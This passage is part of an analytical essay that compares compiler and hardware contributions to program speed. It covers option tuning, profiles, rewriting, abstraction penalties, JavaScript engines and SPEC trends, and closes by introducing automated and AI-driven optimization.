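The average also overstates how well the method works. Gao and colleagues left out programs that earlier work had shown to gain less than 1%. Some programs gained over 30%, but the median gain was only 8%. Picking the fastest of 500 builds also favors builds that happen to have a good memory layout, especially as some of the options control where code sits in memory. A few options relax the rules of the language, and the researchers accepted any build that gave the right output in their tests, a check that a compiler can't rely on. On the other hand, GCC doesn't let users change the order of its passes, so a search that could reorder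 them might find larger gains.

The search also had diminishing returns. The first 50 trials produced an average gain of 8.8%, and the next 450 added only 3.6 percentage points. Choosing better among GCC's existing optimizations seems to yield a gain of around 10%, and a much longer search of the same options is unlikely to double that.

### Headroom from profiles

A compiler normally has to guess which code runs most often. Profile-guided optimization replaces those guesses with measurements, so it should help a lot if bad guesses were a major obstacle. Liu and colleagues tested this with nine integer programs from SPEC CPU 2017. The table shows geometric mean speedup ratios over -O3, calculated from their results.

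| Processor and type of profile | GCC 12 | Clang 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, counters inserted in the program | 1.013 | 1.011 |
| Intel, sampling of the running program | 0.995 | 0.974 |
| Arm, counters inserted in the program | 1.023 | 1.031 |

Exact counts made the programs only 1% to 3% faster on average, and profiles from sampling made them slightly slower. Liu and colleagues say the gain from counters was 2% to 10% on all the SPEC integer programs, but that doesn't match their own tables. On the Intel processor, three of the nine programs ran slower when GCC had exact counts.

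Larger programs benefit more from profiles. The survey cites gains of 5% to 30% for real applications, and profiles from counters made Clang itself 9% to 15% faster in the test described earlier. A large program can have more hot code than fits in the instruction cache, so a profile helps by showing which functions to place together. For most of the SPEC programs, either the compiler's estimates of which code is hot are already good enough, or it has no better way to compile that code even when a profile identifies it.

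### Headroom from rewriting

Programmers can achieve much larger gains by rewriting the code. The best-known example is a matrix multiplication case study from an MIT course. Leiserson taught it in the first lecture, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (2018), and he and his colleagues later used it in a 2020 article in *Science*. *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023) gives timings from a later version of the course for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices.

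| Version | Running time | Gain over previous version | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 s | | |
| Java | 2,387 s | 8.8 times | New program |
| C | 1,156 s | 2.1 times | New program |
| C with the loops in a different order | 178 s | 6.5 times | Change to the source code |
| The same, with optimization flags | 55 s | 3.3 times | Compiler |

The final version is 385 times as fast as the first, but only the last factor of 3.3 came from switching on the compiler's optimizations. The 18-fold gain from Python to C required rewriting the program in a language that gives the compiler much more information about the program's data. A C programmer declares that a variable holds a number of a certain size, while a Python variable may hold a number at one moment and text the next.

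A compiler could, however, legally make the change in loop order. C stores matrices row by row, and the new order lets the innermost loop read along the rows instead of jumping down a column. Each number in the result is still the sum of the same products, added in the same order, so even the rounding is identical. The compiler only has to check that the result doesn't overlap the other two matrices in memory. Schardl's figures show how much a legal change can speed up a program, but not that compilers miss this one, since the course changed the loop order before turning on the optimization flags.

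Even the 55-second version reached only 0.3% of the computer's peak speed, partly because it ran on a single processor core. A programmer can get closer to the peak by dividing the work among the cores, using SIMD instructions, and processing the matrices in cache-sized blocks, as compilers did for matrix300. Most of these changes need not alter any results, so in principle a compiler could make them.

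The techniques are also decades old. In their 1971 catalogue, Allen and Cocke unrolled and merged the loops of a plain matrix multiplication so that it works on blocks of two rows and two columns. Each number it reads from the matrices is then used in two multiplications instead of one. A strict compiler couldn't take their last step, which adds pairs of products together before adding them to the total, because that can change the rounding. Faster algorithms such as Strassen's, which needs fewer multiplications, change the rounding more, and only the programmer can decide whether that's acceptable.

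Adjusting a compiler's options doesn't lead to this kind of restructuring. One of the 36 programs that Gao and colleagues tuned was a plain matrix multiplication, and after 500 trials it ran just 3% faster.

Matrix multiplication is an extreme case because the program uses each number thousands of times in a completely regular pattern. A compiler or a chess engine spends its time making decisions and handling scattered pieces of data, so it offers fewer such opportunities for speedup. Nobody knows how fast the best possible version of such a program would be, or how far today's compiled code falls short of it.

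Gains from optimizations that compilers already have are therefore slow mainly because little is left. If GCC's developers delivered the whole 12.4% from option tuning to every user over the next ten years, programs would take 59 years to double in speed at that rate. Keeping up Proebsting's 4% a year for the same decade would take a gain of 47%. The rest of that gain would have to come from restructuring loops and data on a scale that compilers rarely manage, and numerical programs, at least, still have plenty of room for such speedups. Changing algorithms could yield still more, but many of those changes depend on knowing what the programmer would accept, which can't be found in the source code.

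## What compilers provide besides faster fixed programs

The tests described so far time the same programs under different compilers. But programmers also change how they write programs, partly according to what the compiler can make fast. If a new compiler speeds up a convenient style that used to be too slow, programmers may adopt that style, and their new programs may run no faster than their old ones. The compiler has still made programming more convenient, but tests on old programs can't measure that benefit.

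### The productivity argument

Bill Pugh, in the reply that Scott cited, also argued that optimization makes high-level constructs fast enough to be practical. If so, work on optimization is partly work on programmer productivity, whereas Proebsting's advice to work on productivity instead of optimization treats the two as separate.

Yannis Smaragdakis put a number on productivity in *Yannis's Law* (2003), which claims that it doubles every six years. His evidence is a small indexing program that David Parnas described in 1972. The program takes lines of text, rotates each line so that every word comes first once, and lists all the results in alphabetical order. Parnas thought a good programmer could write it in a week or two. Smaragdakis thought a good programmer in 2003 should need an hour or two. With a 40-hour week, that is a factor of 40 in 31 years:

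annual rate = 40^(1/31) − 1 = 12.6%

doubling time = 31 · ln 2 / ln 40 = 5.8 years

Over the same 31 years, Proebsting's law would make programs only 3.3 times as fast.

Both times are guesses, but changing them affects the doubling time only moderately. It would be 7.2 years if the task went from one week to two hours, and 4.9 years if it went from two weeks to one hour. The choice of task is a bigger weakness. The program mostly splits and sorts text, and modern languages come with ready-made routines for both. A single small program is also weak evidence of how much faster a team can build a large system.

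The law also doesn't separate the effect of compilers from other causes. Smaragdakis attributes the productivity gain to reusable software, better tools, languages and education, and faster machines that let programmers choose convenient solutions over efficient ones. Optimizing compilers also make convenient solutions run faster, so some of the gain may come from optimization. The six-year and 18-year figures therefore can't show which kind of research yields more benefit.

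### Bernstein and Regehr

Daniel Bernstein was harsher about compiler optimization than Proebsting in his 2015 conference talk *The death of optimizing compilers*. He argued that code is increasingly either so hot that experts should tune it by hand or so cold that its speed doesn't matter, which leaves little for an optimizing compiler to do.

His example is a program that displays a file. An old processor takes 0.4 seconds to open the file, 0.8 to display it and 0.4 to clean up. Later, processors are four times as fast and the user opens files four times as large. Opening and cleaning up now take 0.1 seconds each, but displaying the file still takes 0.8, so displaying has gone from half of the running time to four fifths. The same thing happens inside the display code, until a few small loops take most of the time.

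Bernstein said experts still beat compilers on such loops. For example, the internet company Cloudflare used hand-written assembly on its servers for ChaCha20, a cipher Bernstein designed.

In *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*, Regehr replied that hand-tuning some hot code is no argument against optimizing compilers. He also cited a compiler engineer at Google who had looked at the data and disagreed that programs divide so neatly into hot and cold code. In the comments on Regehr's post, another Google engineer, whose team collects profiles from the company's computers, said the profiles were very flat, meaning that many functions each take a small share of the time. A reader counted about 400 functions in the top 80% of running time in the published charts.

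At that level, the average function among the 400 takes 0.2% of the time. Saving 5% by rewriting functions to run twice as fast would mean rewriting about 50 average ones, which together take 10% of the time. A compiler that makes all the code 5% faster saves about as much without anyone changing the source.

Another commenter objected that mature programs have flat profiles because programmers have already fixed the hot spots. Bernstein had called that view obsolete, because hot spots get hotter as data grows. But if that explanation does hold for Google's profiles, it supports Regehr's case, because a compiler can still speed up what remains after hand-tuning.

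Regehr's other arguments apply however a program's running time is spread across its code. People who can tune code well are scarce and expensive, and hand-tuned code costs more to maintain. Optimization also makes programs smaller, including the code that rarely runs, which matters on cheap devices with little storage. High-level languages rely on the optimizer to remove the overhead of their abstractions. Regehr guessed that only a few thousand people work on compiler optimization, while nearly everyone benefits. A gain of 1% a year is slow but can be worth far more than it costs, because it reaches so much software.

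Bernstein's point about the hottest code still holds. One commenter reported rewriting a program from a 1982 book on efficient programming. With GCC 5.2 compiling both versions at -O3, the source changes made the program 2.7 times as fast, and processor-specific tuning then doubled its speed. However, the commenter found that most of the source changes sped up the program in ways the compiler's optimizations didn't, so a programmer who wants the fastest code needs both source changes and compiler optimizations.

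Bernstein still wanted automatic tools. His slides end with Donald Knuth's 1974 proposal that the programmer write a clear program and then tell a tool which transformations to apply. This would let the programmer supply facts that a compiler can't find in the source code. An audience member later pointed out that such a tool would itself be an optimizing compiler.

Tratt, a researcher who also heard the talk, agreed with Bernstein that most people don't care about speed most of the time. But he guessed, without data, that optimizing compilers raise the number of people who needn't care from about 80 in 100 to 99. That would cut the number who have to worry about speed from about 20 to one.

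### Paying for abstraction

An abstraction lets a programmer ignore some detail, such as how a program stores a list. It often adds function calls and temporary objects, which the compiler must remove for the program to run as fast as plain code. Stepanov, in *KAI's version of Stepanov Benchmark*, defined the "abstraction penalty" as the factor by which C++'s abstractions slow a program down. An ideal compiler would make the benchmark's 13 results equal, and the benchmark averages the slowdowns with a geometric mean. Cox (2008), who took over the benchmark, wrote that the original tests once showed large penalties but compilers had since improved. He added sorting tests on which some compilers still did badly.

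A game programmer measured an extreme case in *"Modern" C++ Lamentations* (2018), using two programs that print 100 Pythagorean triples. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that form the sides of a right triangle. The plain version uses three nested loops. The other uses "ranges", a style that builds the list of triples from reusable parts.

Without optimization, the plain version took 2 milliseconds and the ranges version 300. With optimization, the plain version took less than a millisecond and the ranges version about one. The timer counted only whole milliseconds, so optimization made the ranges version between 150 and 300 times as fast.

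*Comparing Pythagorean triples in C++, D, and Rust* gives timings for the same problem in each language. The table's ratios come from those timings, and its last column uses Proebsting's assumption of 36 years of research.

| Version | Unoptimized | Optimized | Speedup ratio | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, dmd compiler | 368 ms | 154 ms | 2.4 | 29 years |
| D, ldc compiler | 580 ms | 154 ms | 3.8 | 19 years |
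| C++, Clang | 597 ms | 154 ms | 3.9 | 18 years |
| Rust, first variant | 9,252 ms | 352 ms | 26 | 8 years |
| Rust, second variant | 6,811 ms | 154 ms | 44 | 7 years |

Four of the five optimized programs took the same time, although their unoptimized times differed by a factor of more than 18. The speedup from turning optimization on therefore depends heavily on programming style. The Rust programs have high speedups because they rely on the optimizer to remove more overhead, and few people would write them that way if it couldn't. Their speedups don't mean that compiler research advanced faster for Rust than for C++.

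Such abstractions can also make programs slower to compile and harder to debug. Compiling the ranges version with optimization took 3.02 seconds, compared with 0.07 for the plain one. The same computer could build an unoptimized copy of SQLite, a database engine with 220,000 lines of code, in 0.9 seconds. An unoptimized build that runs 150 times slower than plain code is useless for debugging an interactive game.

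### JavaScript after 2007

Better compilation expanded what people could do with JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. The developers of WebKit, the browser engine behind Apple's Safari, published speeds for four versions of their JavaScript engine in *Introducing SquirrelFish Extreme*. They measured speed as the number of times per minute the engine could run the SunSpider benchmark suite.

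| Engine version | Runs per minute | Ratio to first version |
|---|---|---|
| WebKit 3.0 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| WebKit 3.1 | 18.8 | 3.5 |
| SquirrelFish | 29.9 | 5.5 |
| SquirrelFish Extreme (September 2008) | 63.6 | 11.8 |

The whole gain took less than a year, a doubling time of under four months. At Proebsting's rate, it would have taken 64 years.

JavaScript had been slow largely because, like Python, it doesn't fix the types of its variables in advance. David Mandelin, who worked on Mozilla's JavaScript team, explained that the interpreter in Firefox 3 took about 40 times as long as Java to add two whole numbers, mostly because it had to work out their types every time. Firefox 3.5 recorded the types used while a loop ran, then compiled machine code for those types, with checks in case they changed.

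Mandelin's test program added up ten million whole numbers. The loop started with integer arithmetic, but at step 65,537 the total became too large for a 32-bit integer, so the engine compiled a second version that used floating-point numbers. The program's running time fell from 990 milliseconds to 45. A C version with floating-point numbers took 15, so JavaScript went from 66 times slower than C to three times slower. (An integer version in C took only 5 milliseconds, but its total would have overflowed.)

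Simple arithmetic loops gained the most. Gal (2008), who worked on the same engine, reported an average 4.6-fold speedup across SunSpider's tests, but the suite as a whole ran only 1.83 times as fast. According to Eich (2008), JavaScript's creator, some of the longest tests spent most of their time on text processing that already ran as compiled C++ code.

These engineers wanted to change what people wrote as well as speed up existing pages. Chromium Blog's *Google Chrome's Need for Speed* (2008) introduced V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's browser, as a way to remove bottlenecks that limited the amount and complexity of JavaScript in web applications. The benchmark programs used layers of abstraction because Google expected developers to write more code of that kind. Eich predicted that people would start writing JavaScript programs that had previously been too slow to run in a browser.

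Developers began to use JavaScript more widely. Node.js, first released in 2009, embeds the V8 engine to run JavaScript outside the browser, and it became one of the most popular ways to use the language. *Teaser—JavaScript* (Wirfs-Brock and Eich, 2020) cites a 2018 survey in which 71.5% of professional developers used JavaScript. Speed wasn't the only reason, since JavaScript already came with every major browser. But large applications would have been much less practical on an engine 12 times slower.

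The rapid gains came from catching up with existing techniques. WebKit's developers switched from interpreting code to compiling it, and borrowed an old technique from the research language Self for recording where each of an object's properties is stored. Once engines had made changes like these, progress slowed. The V8 team (2018) found that Chrome's score on V8's original benchmark leveled off around 2013, although its score on Speedometer, a newer suite modeled on web applications, kept rising. When the V8 team (2023) added a new optimizing compiler, the Speedometer score improved by 6% and the score on another suite by 8.2%.

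Compilation also matters much less to some programs than to others. The V8 team tested a mode of its engine that interprets all JavaScript instead of compiling it. The score on a suite of developer tools fell by 80%, but a simulated session of browsing and watching videos in YouTube's television app slowed by only 6%. Much of what people do with JavaScript would now run acceptably without the optimizing compiler, as Bernstein would expect.

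### The effect on the 18-year figure

Suppose a convenient programming style makes programs three times slower, so programmers avoid it. A new compiler then removes the slowdown. Timing old benchmarks with the old and new compilers shows no gain, because none of the benchmarks use that style. Programmers begin to use it, and their new programs run as fast as their old ones but take less work to write. Timing these new programs with both compilers would show that the new compiler makes them three times faster.

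Proebsting's 18-year doubling time and the longer ones from release comparisons leave out part of what compilers have contributed. As Regehr wrote in an earlier post, good optimization research often makes practical a style of programming that people had thought impossibly slow, instead of speeding up old code.

Nobody has measured how large the missing part is. The ratio of 3 would exaggerate it, because programmers could have written plain, fast code all along. Compilers saved them work, and the amount depends on how much easier the new style is. No speedup ratio measures that, so the 18-year figure can't be soundly corrected for it. For someone who only wants existing programs to run faster, the slow doubling times apply without correction.

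Gains from removing abstraction penalties also run out once abstract code runs as fast as plain code. Further gains of this kind come only when programmers want to use another abstraction that is still too slow.

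## Setting compiler gains against hardware gains

By Proebsting's figures, compilers sped up programs by 4% a year and hardware by 60%, so hardware doubled their speed about 12 times as often. However, the 60% came from an unusually good period for hardware and probably included some of the gains from compilers.

### Transistors and speed

Moore's law is about how many transistors fit on a chip, and extra transistors make a program faster only if designers find a good use for them. Moore's law alone therefore doesn't explain the 60% that Scott, like many others, attributed to it. Hennessy and Patterson (2019) recount in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* that Moore predicted in 1965 that transistor density would double every year, then changed this to every two years in 1975.

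Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012), in *CPU DB*, describe a database of 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. In the 25 years after Intel released its 386 processor in 1985, the number of transistors on a processor grew 16,000-fold, doubling every 21 months. To separate the effects of design and manufacturing, they estimated how fast each processor would run if the same factory process had produced them all. They assumed clock speed would rise in line with the speed of one simple circuit, whose delay manufacturers often publish. After this adjustment, performance rose with the number of transistors to the power 0.37, so doubling the transistors made a processor only about 29% faster (2^0.37 = 1.29). Smaller transistors also switch faster, but the adjustment removes that benefit.

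Scott used Moore's law, not timings of programs, to calculate that hardware became 80,000 times faster in 25 years. Hennessy and Patterson's growth rates, 22% a year until about 1986 and 52% a year after that, give a speedup of about 4,000 times for the 25 years to 2001.

### Compiler gains inside hardware scores

Computer makers usually test a new processor with a recent compiler, so SPEC scores can rise from one processor to the next partly because the compiler improved.

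In *Processor Performance Climbs Steadily*, an article in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, Linley Gwennap (1995) estimated how much compilers add to measured processor gains. He found that Intel's x86 processors had improved by about 40% a year from 1979 until the 486, and by 50% a year after that. These figures tend to exclude compiler progress, because he scaled the oldest chips' scores to those of modern chips running code from current compilers. He wrote that compiler enhancements added "another 5–10%", which brought the total closer to the usual rule of thumb of 60% a year. Proebsting's 60% is probably the same rule of thumb, in which case it counts compiler gains as hardware gains.

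Gwennap didn't explain how he arrived at 5–10%, and the figure could mean two things. If compilers raised the total annual improvement from 50% to between 55% and 60%, they sped up programs by 3.3% to 6.7% a year, a range that includes Proebsting's 4%. If compilers alone sped up programs by 5% to 10% a year, they doubled program speed in only seven to 14 years.

He also estimated that better manufacturing alone would speed up existing designs by about 40% a year, through higher clock speeds and larger caches. That leaves only about 7% a year for new x86 designs, no more than compilers may have added. Danowitz and colleagues credit design with much more, finding that manufacturing and microarchitecture (a processor's internal organization) contributed about equally to the gains since the 386. Part of the disagreement may be about clock speeds, which rose faster than transistor speeds because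 designers split each instruction's work into more, shorter steps.

In the CPU DB analysis, performance improved a hundredfold after adjusting for manufacturing, or about 20% a year. This gain also includes better compilers and other software. If compilers improved by 4% a year, they account for a factor of 2.7, which leaves a factor of 37 for processor design.

#### One program, 18 times faster

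Libquantum, a program in SPEC's 2006 suite that spends much of its time in a single loop, is the clearest case of better compilers raising scores used to compare hardware. Danowitz and colleagues collected its scores on one generation of Intel processors, called Bloomfield, between 2008 and 2012. The scores rose 18-fold as compilers improved, although the hardware stayed the same. The suite's overall integer score is the geometric mean of 12 programs' scores, so libquantum alone would have raised it by 27% (the twelfth root of 18 is 1.27), or about 6% a year over four years. That is more than Proebsting's law predicts from compiler improvements across all programs.

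Danowitz and colleagues also warned that for many supposedly single-core scores, the compiler had spread loops across several cores. The practice later became almost universal. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, found settings for parallel code in 99.93% of the results for the 2017 suite. In their statistical model of results since 1995, scores with such settings were nine times as high as scores without them for the same number of cores. This ratio overstates the settings' effect, because the model ignores the date of each result and newer computers were more likely to use the settings.

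*A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* leaves out the programs most affected by parallelization and still finds that speed grew by 21% a year between 2004 and 2012. Hennessy and Patterson give 23% for about the same period, so parallelized benchmarks don't explain much of the growth.

Compiler tuning can also distort comparisons between processor generations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*, most of the results affected by Intel's optimization for the XML converter xalancbmk came from Intel's fourth-generation Xeon server processors. The optimization exaggerated that generation's improvement over the third, and would make the improvement in a later generation tested without it look smaller than it was.

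Published scores also give a rough check on recent compiler progress when a company retests the same hardware with newer software. SPEC (2025) lists an xFusion server with Intel's Xeon 6517P processor and software from April 2024, and SPEC (2026) lists the same model with software from April 2026. The GCC benchmark took 268 seconds with the older software and 250 with the newer. The Perl interpreter's time hardly changed, going from 324 to 322 seconds. For these two programs and three others (mcf, omnetpp and xalancbmk), the geometric mean gain is 3.4% in two years, a doubling time of 42 years. But the older test ran 64 copies of each program at once and the newer one ran 32, and software other than the compiler may have changed too. The result is at least similar to the 39 years found for Clang.

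### Single-thread growth by period

A program that runs on one core benefits only from single-thread speed. Hennessy and Patterson's chart of integer performance divides the history of that speed into five periods. The dates are approximate, and the doubling times in the table are calculated from the annual rates.

| Period | Main development | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | Complex instruction sets | 22% | 3.5 years |
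| 1986–2003 | Simple instruction sets | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | Power limits, first multicore chips | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | Limited gains from more cores | 12% | 6 years |
| 2015–2018 | "End of the Line" | 3% | 23 years |

Proebsting wrote near the end of the period when hardware improved fastest. Until then, designers could rely on Dennard scaling: as transistors shrank, each used less power, so a chip could hold more of them and run them faster without getting hotter. Hennessy and Patterson say this scaling began to fail significantly in 2007 and had almost stopped by 2012. Chip makers therefore put more cores on each chip instead of making one core run faster.

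Patterson presented the last rate in a 2018 talk at the @Scale conference in San Jose. IEEE Spectrum's *David Patterson Says It's Time for New Computer Architectures and Software Languages* (2018) quoted him as saying that the speed of a single program had grown by only 3% the year before and was "doubling every 20 years", which works out to 3.5% a year. Hardware gains had thus slowed to about the rate that Proebsting had called depressing for compilers.

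Growth has since sped up. *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), a post on Jones's blog Shape of Code, fits a trend line to the integer scores for each SPEC suite. Scores for the 2017 suite grew by 10.5% a year, doubling every seven years. This rate is a better guide to the present than Patterson's because it comes from about eight years of results instead of one.

Jones's rates for earlier suites are much lower than Hennessy and Patterson's, at about 26% a year for the 1992 and 1995 suites and 14% for the 2000 suite. Jones's rates imply that speed rose only about fourfold between 1996 and 2004, while *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* found a 28-fold increase, or 52% a year. Jones's early rates are probably too low, because average clock speed alone rose sevenfold between the computers tested on the 1995 suite and those tested on the 2000 suite, according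 to Wang and colleagues.

For recent years, the sources agree better. Wang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores since 1995:

log(score) = 2.69 × t^0.25 − 9.14

Here *t* is the number of months since August 1995, and the logarithm is natural. The fourth root makes growth slow steadily. The doubling time reaches 29 months by March 2004 and 66 months (13% growth a year) by October 2020, and the curve predicts 78 months (11% a year) by April 2027. The start of the curve is less believable, with a doubling time of only six months in 1996, because a fourth root rises extremely fast near zero.

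*KHARMA* (2024), which describes a program for simulating magnetized plasma near black holes, reports that single-core scores on PassMark have grown in proportion to 2^(0.12t) since 2008, with *t* in years. That is 8.7% a year, or a doubling every 8.3 years. PassMark is a benchmark that people run on their own computers. TechSpot (2025) reported that its average processor scores fell in early 2025 for the first time in 20 years, but the drop covered only two months, and such averages also change when different people submit results.

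Single-thread speed has therefore been growing by roughly 9% to 13% a year. Clock speed no longer explains much of this growth. In *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance*, Jones analyzed 9,161 results from the 2017 suite and found that a processor's score rose with the 0.72 power of memory bandwidth but only the 0.2 power of clock frequency. The fastest memory had 2.7 times the bandwidth of the slowest, enough to double the score.

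Some of that may not be due to memory. Newer computers have faster memory, but they also have larger caches, and their makers test them with newer compilers. Jones's model has no term for the date, so its estimate of the effect of memory bandwidth may include gains from those other improvements.

It will soon be harder to extend the single-thread series. SPEC retired the 2017 suite on November 17, 2026. According to *SPEC CPU* (2026), several integer programs in the new suite can use many threads at once. Their scores will reflect the number of cores as well as the speed of each one.

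### Parallel chips and accelerators

A program that can divide its work among many cores has done much better. *KHARMA* gives these trends:

| Hardware | What the trend measures | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor core | PassMark score | 8.7% | 8.3 years |
| Whole processor | PassMark score | 32% | 2.5 years |
| Graphics processor (GPU) | Theoretical peak arithmetic speed | 40% | 2.0 years |

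The GPU rate is an upper limit rather than a measured speedup, since a real program rarely keeps every arithmetic unit busy. More cores also help less if some of the work must run in sequence. By Amdahl's law, a program that spends 1% of its single-core running time on sequential work runs about 39 times as fast on 64 cores, and one that spends 10% runs about nine times as fast.

Specialized chips can bring a large gain with a single new design. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for running neural networks, went into service in 2015. Hennessy and Patterson report that it was 29 times as fast as a general-purpose processor on a weighted average of six tasks from Google's data centers. However, the chip doesn't speed up programs such as text editors or compilers.

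### How the ratio changed

A simple way to compare the two rates is to divide the compiler's doubling time by the hardware's:

ratio = ln(1 + hardware rate) / ln(1 + compiler rate)

Benchmark scores include both hardware and compiler gains, so finding the hardware gain requires dividing out the compiler gain. If scores grow by 52% a year and compilers improve by 2.7%, hardware improves by 1.52/1.027 − 1, or 48%. At these rates, hardware doubles program speed every 1.8 years, while compilers take 26 years, about 15 times as long.

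The table repeats this calculation with the compiler rate that best matches each period. The first four growth rates for scores come from Hennessy and Patterson, and the last comes from Jones.

| Period | Growth in scores | Compiler rate | Hardware alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 2.7% (Scott's integer average) | 48% | 15 |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 1.4% (GCC 4.0 to 4.5) | 21% | 14 |
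| 2011–2015 | 12% | 1.7% (GCC 4.2 to 4.8) | 10% | 6 |
| 2015–2018 | 3% | 1.2% (LLVM 2.7 to 11) | 2% | 1.5 |
| 2017–2025 | 10.5% | 1.8% (Clang 8 to 20) | 9% | 5 |

The ratio of hardware growth to compiler growth hardly changed at first, because hardware growth fell by more than half and the measured compiler rate fell by about half. The ratio then dropped to around 5 because single-thread hardware growth kept slowing while the compiler rate stayed about the same.

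These ratios are rough. Scott's 2.7% is an average since 1955, and using Proebsting's 4% instead would lower the first ratio from 15 to 10. The last ratio depends on eight programs. It would be about 2 at the top of the confidence interval for Clang's gain, and it would grow without limit toward the bottom, where the gain is zero. Companies also use their own compilers and tune them for SPEC, so compilers may contribute more to published scores than the GCC and Clang rates suggest.

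The ratio has not fallen for parallel programs. If compilers double program speed every 39 years, the ratio is 16 on the trend for whole processors and 19 on the trend for GPUs. Proebsting's contrast with hardware still holds for software that can use many cores but is much weaker for other software.

### Work that moves between hardware and compilers

Even a perfect set of benchmarks couldn't divide all the credit between hardware and compilers, because each depends on the other. Hennessy and Patterson express a program's running time as a product:

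time per program = instructions per program × clock cycles per instruction × time per clock cycle

The compiler chooses a program's instructions, which affects how many there are and how many cycles they take. The processor's designers decide which instructions exist, how many cycles each one needs and how long a cycle lasts.

**Simple instruction sets.** Until the early 1980s, processor designers added more and more elaborate instructions, partly to help people who wrote machine instructions by hand. Compilers rarely need such elaborate instructions. John Cocke's group at IBM changed its research compilers to use only the simplest instructions of an existing IBM computer, and programs ran up to three times as fast.

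Reduced instruction set computers (RISC) took this further by leaving out the elaborate instructions. Engineers at Digital later found that the complex design executed only about 75% as many instructions as RISC but needed five to six times as many cycles for each, so RISC chips were about four times as fast. RISC chips relied on compilers to build complicated operations out of simple instructions and to keep values in registers, which Chaitin's graph-coloring method for allocating registers made much easier. Hardware and compiler designers therefore share the credit for some of the 52% a year in the table.

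Work has also moved from compilers into hardware. *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024) lists out-of-order execution among the techniques that let processors find instructions in a sequential program that can run at the same time. A compiler can reorder instructions too, but only before the program runs, while a processor can reorder them during the run in response to events such as a slow read from memory.

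The processor also predicts which way each branch will go. Hennessy and Patterson describe a core with up to 60 instructions in progress, about 15 of them branches. To predict all 15 correctly 90% of the time, it must predict each one with 99.3% accuracy (0.993^15 = 0.90). On SPEC's integer programs, wrong predictions wasted 19% of the instructions that an Intel Core i7 executed. A compiler would still usually do worse, since many branches depend on data that is available only when the program runs.

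*Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015), a blog post, mentions as a defense of compiler research that some optimizations end up in hardware, so compilers get too little credit. Instruction scheduling on AMD's Opteron is an example. Programs still get the speedup, but it is now counted as a hardware gain.

With Itanium, Intel and Hewlett-Packard tried to move the work of finding operations that could run at once back to the compiler, which had to pack several of them into each long instruction. In principle, this made the hardware simpler. It worked well for regular scientific programs but badly for integer programs, whose branches and cache misses are hard to predict. Donald Knuth later said the necessary compilers were "basically impossible to write". Intel had advertised a faster processor, but most programs couldn't benefit from it without those compilers.

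Wider SIMD units and more cores speed up a program only if a programmer or compiler produces code that uses them. In the matrix multiplication example that Hennessy and Patterson borrow from Leiserson, running the loops on many cores made the program about eight times as fast, and SIMD instructions later made it another nine times as fast.

Compilers still leave much of this hardware unused. Clang 11 couldn't convert four of the plain filters in *On Proebsting's Law* to SIMD code, and GCC 10 converted only one of those four. *Adaptation Fidelity of SPEC CPU2026* (2026) compares 23 programs from SPEC's new suite with the original applications on an AmpereOne processor. SPEC's versions of the chess engine Stockfish and of astcenc, which compresses images for 3D graphics, ran much slower than the originals. SPEC had removed the programs' hand-written processor-specific code to make them portable,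 and the compiler didn't make up for the loss.

Specialized chips, or accelerators, depend even more on software than ordinary processors do, and a faster one is of little use until a compiler supports it. An ordinary processor manages its caches automatically, but software has to manage the 24-megabyte memory on Google's TPU. A compiler called XLA translates programs written in TensorFlow, a language for describing neural networks, into code for TPUs or GPUs.

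When hardware and compilers improve together, the share of the speedup credited to each depends on the test. Suppose a new processor with wider SIMD units runs old code 1.1 times as fast, and a new compiler that can use those units makes programs 1.05 times as fast on the old processor. If the two gains were independent, the combined speedup would be 1.1 × 1.05, or about 1.16. But programs built with the new compiler might run 1.5 times as fast on the new processor, with the extra factor of 1.3 coming from using the two together. Testing all four combinations of old and new processor and compiler would measure that factor, but it wouldn't settle how to divide the credit for it.

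### People and money

Slower improvement may still be the better investment if it costs much less, but the available figures cover only a small part of the spending on either compilers or hardware.

Hennessy and Patterson report that AMD and Intel used 500-person design teams, along with better manufacturing, to catch up with RISC chips. Gwennap thought that the rise in x86 performance growth from 40% to 50% a year probably reflected Intel's larger investment in designs and factories, but he didn't say how much Intel invested.

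Regehr guesses that a few thousand people work on compiler optimization. Dividing 3,000 people by Clang's 1.8% a year gives about 1,700 people for each percentage point of annual improvement. The same calculation for two processor design teams of 500 people each, using the 20% a year from the CPU DB analysis, gives only 50 people per point, which would make processor design look more than 30 times as productive.

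That comparison is very unfair to compilers. It leaves out other chip designers and everyone who develops manufacturing processes, factory equipment and memory chips, without whom the design teams would have had few extra transistors to use. Regehr's few thousand are spread over many compilers, languages and processors, and only some of them contributed to Clang's gain. The periods also don't match, and part of the 20% came from software. The actual effort per percentage point could be lower for either compilers or hardware.

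Small groups have produced large gains in both hardware and compilers. In 1982 and 1983, a few graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford built RISC chips that were arguably better than what industry could make at the time. Chow wrote an optimizer as a doctoral project that nearly doubled the speed of small programs. These students were working on ideas that companies had not yet fully used. Sustaining growth in a mature product took far more people.

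Compiler improvements are cheaper to distribute than hardware improvements. A faster processor helps only people who buy a new computer, and its maker has to manufacture every copy. A better compiler can speed up programs on computers people already own, and copying it costs almost nothing, although someone has to recompile and test the programs. For a company with 100,000 busy servers, a compiler that makes all its software 2% faster frees about 2,000 of them. To add the same capacity with hardware, the company would have to buy and power about 2,000 more servers.

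## Compiler improvement by search, machine learning and AI agents

People wrote nearly all the optimizations in the compilers discussed so far, and those compilers typically made programs 1% to 4% faster each year. Researchers have long tried to automate parts of this work, and AI agents now write optimizations and whole compilers. If automation made ordinary programs much faster than GCC or LLVM can at their best settings, it would clearly have changed that rate. But many of the largest published gains were measured against a weaker baseline or on a single small routine.

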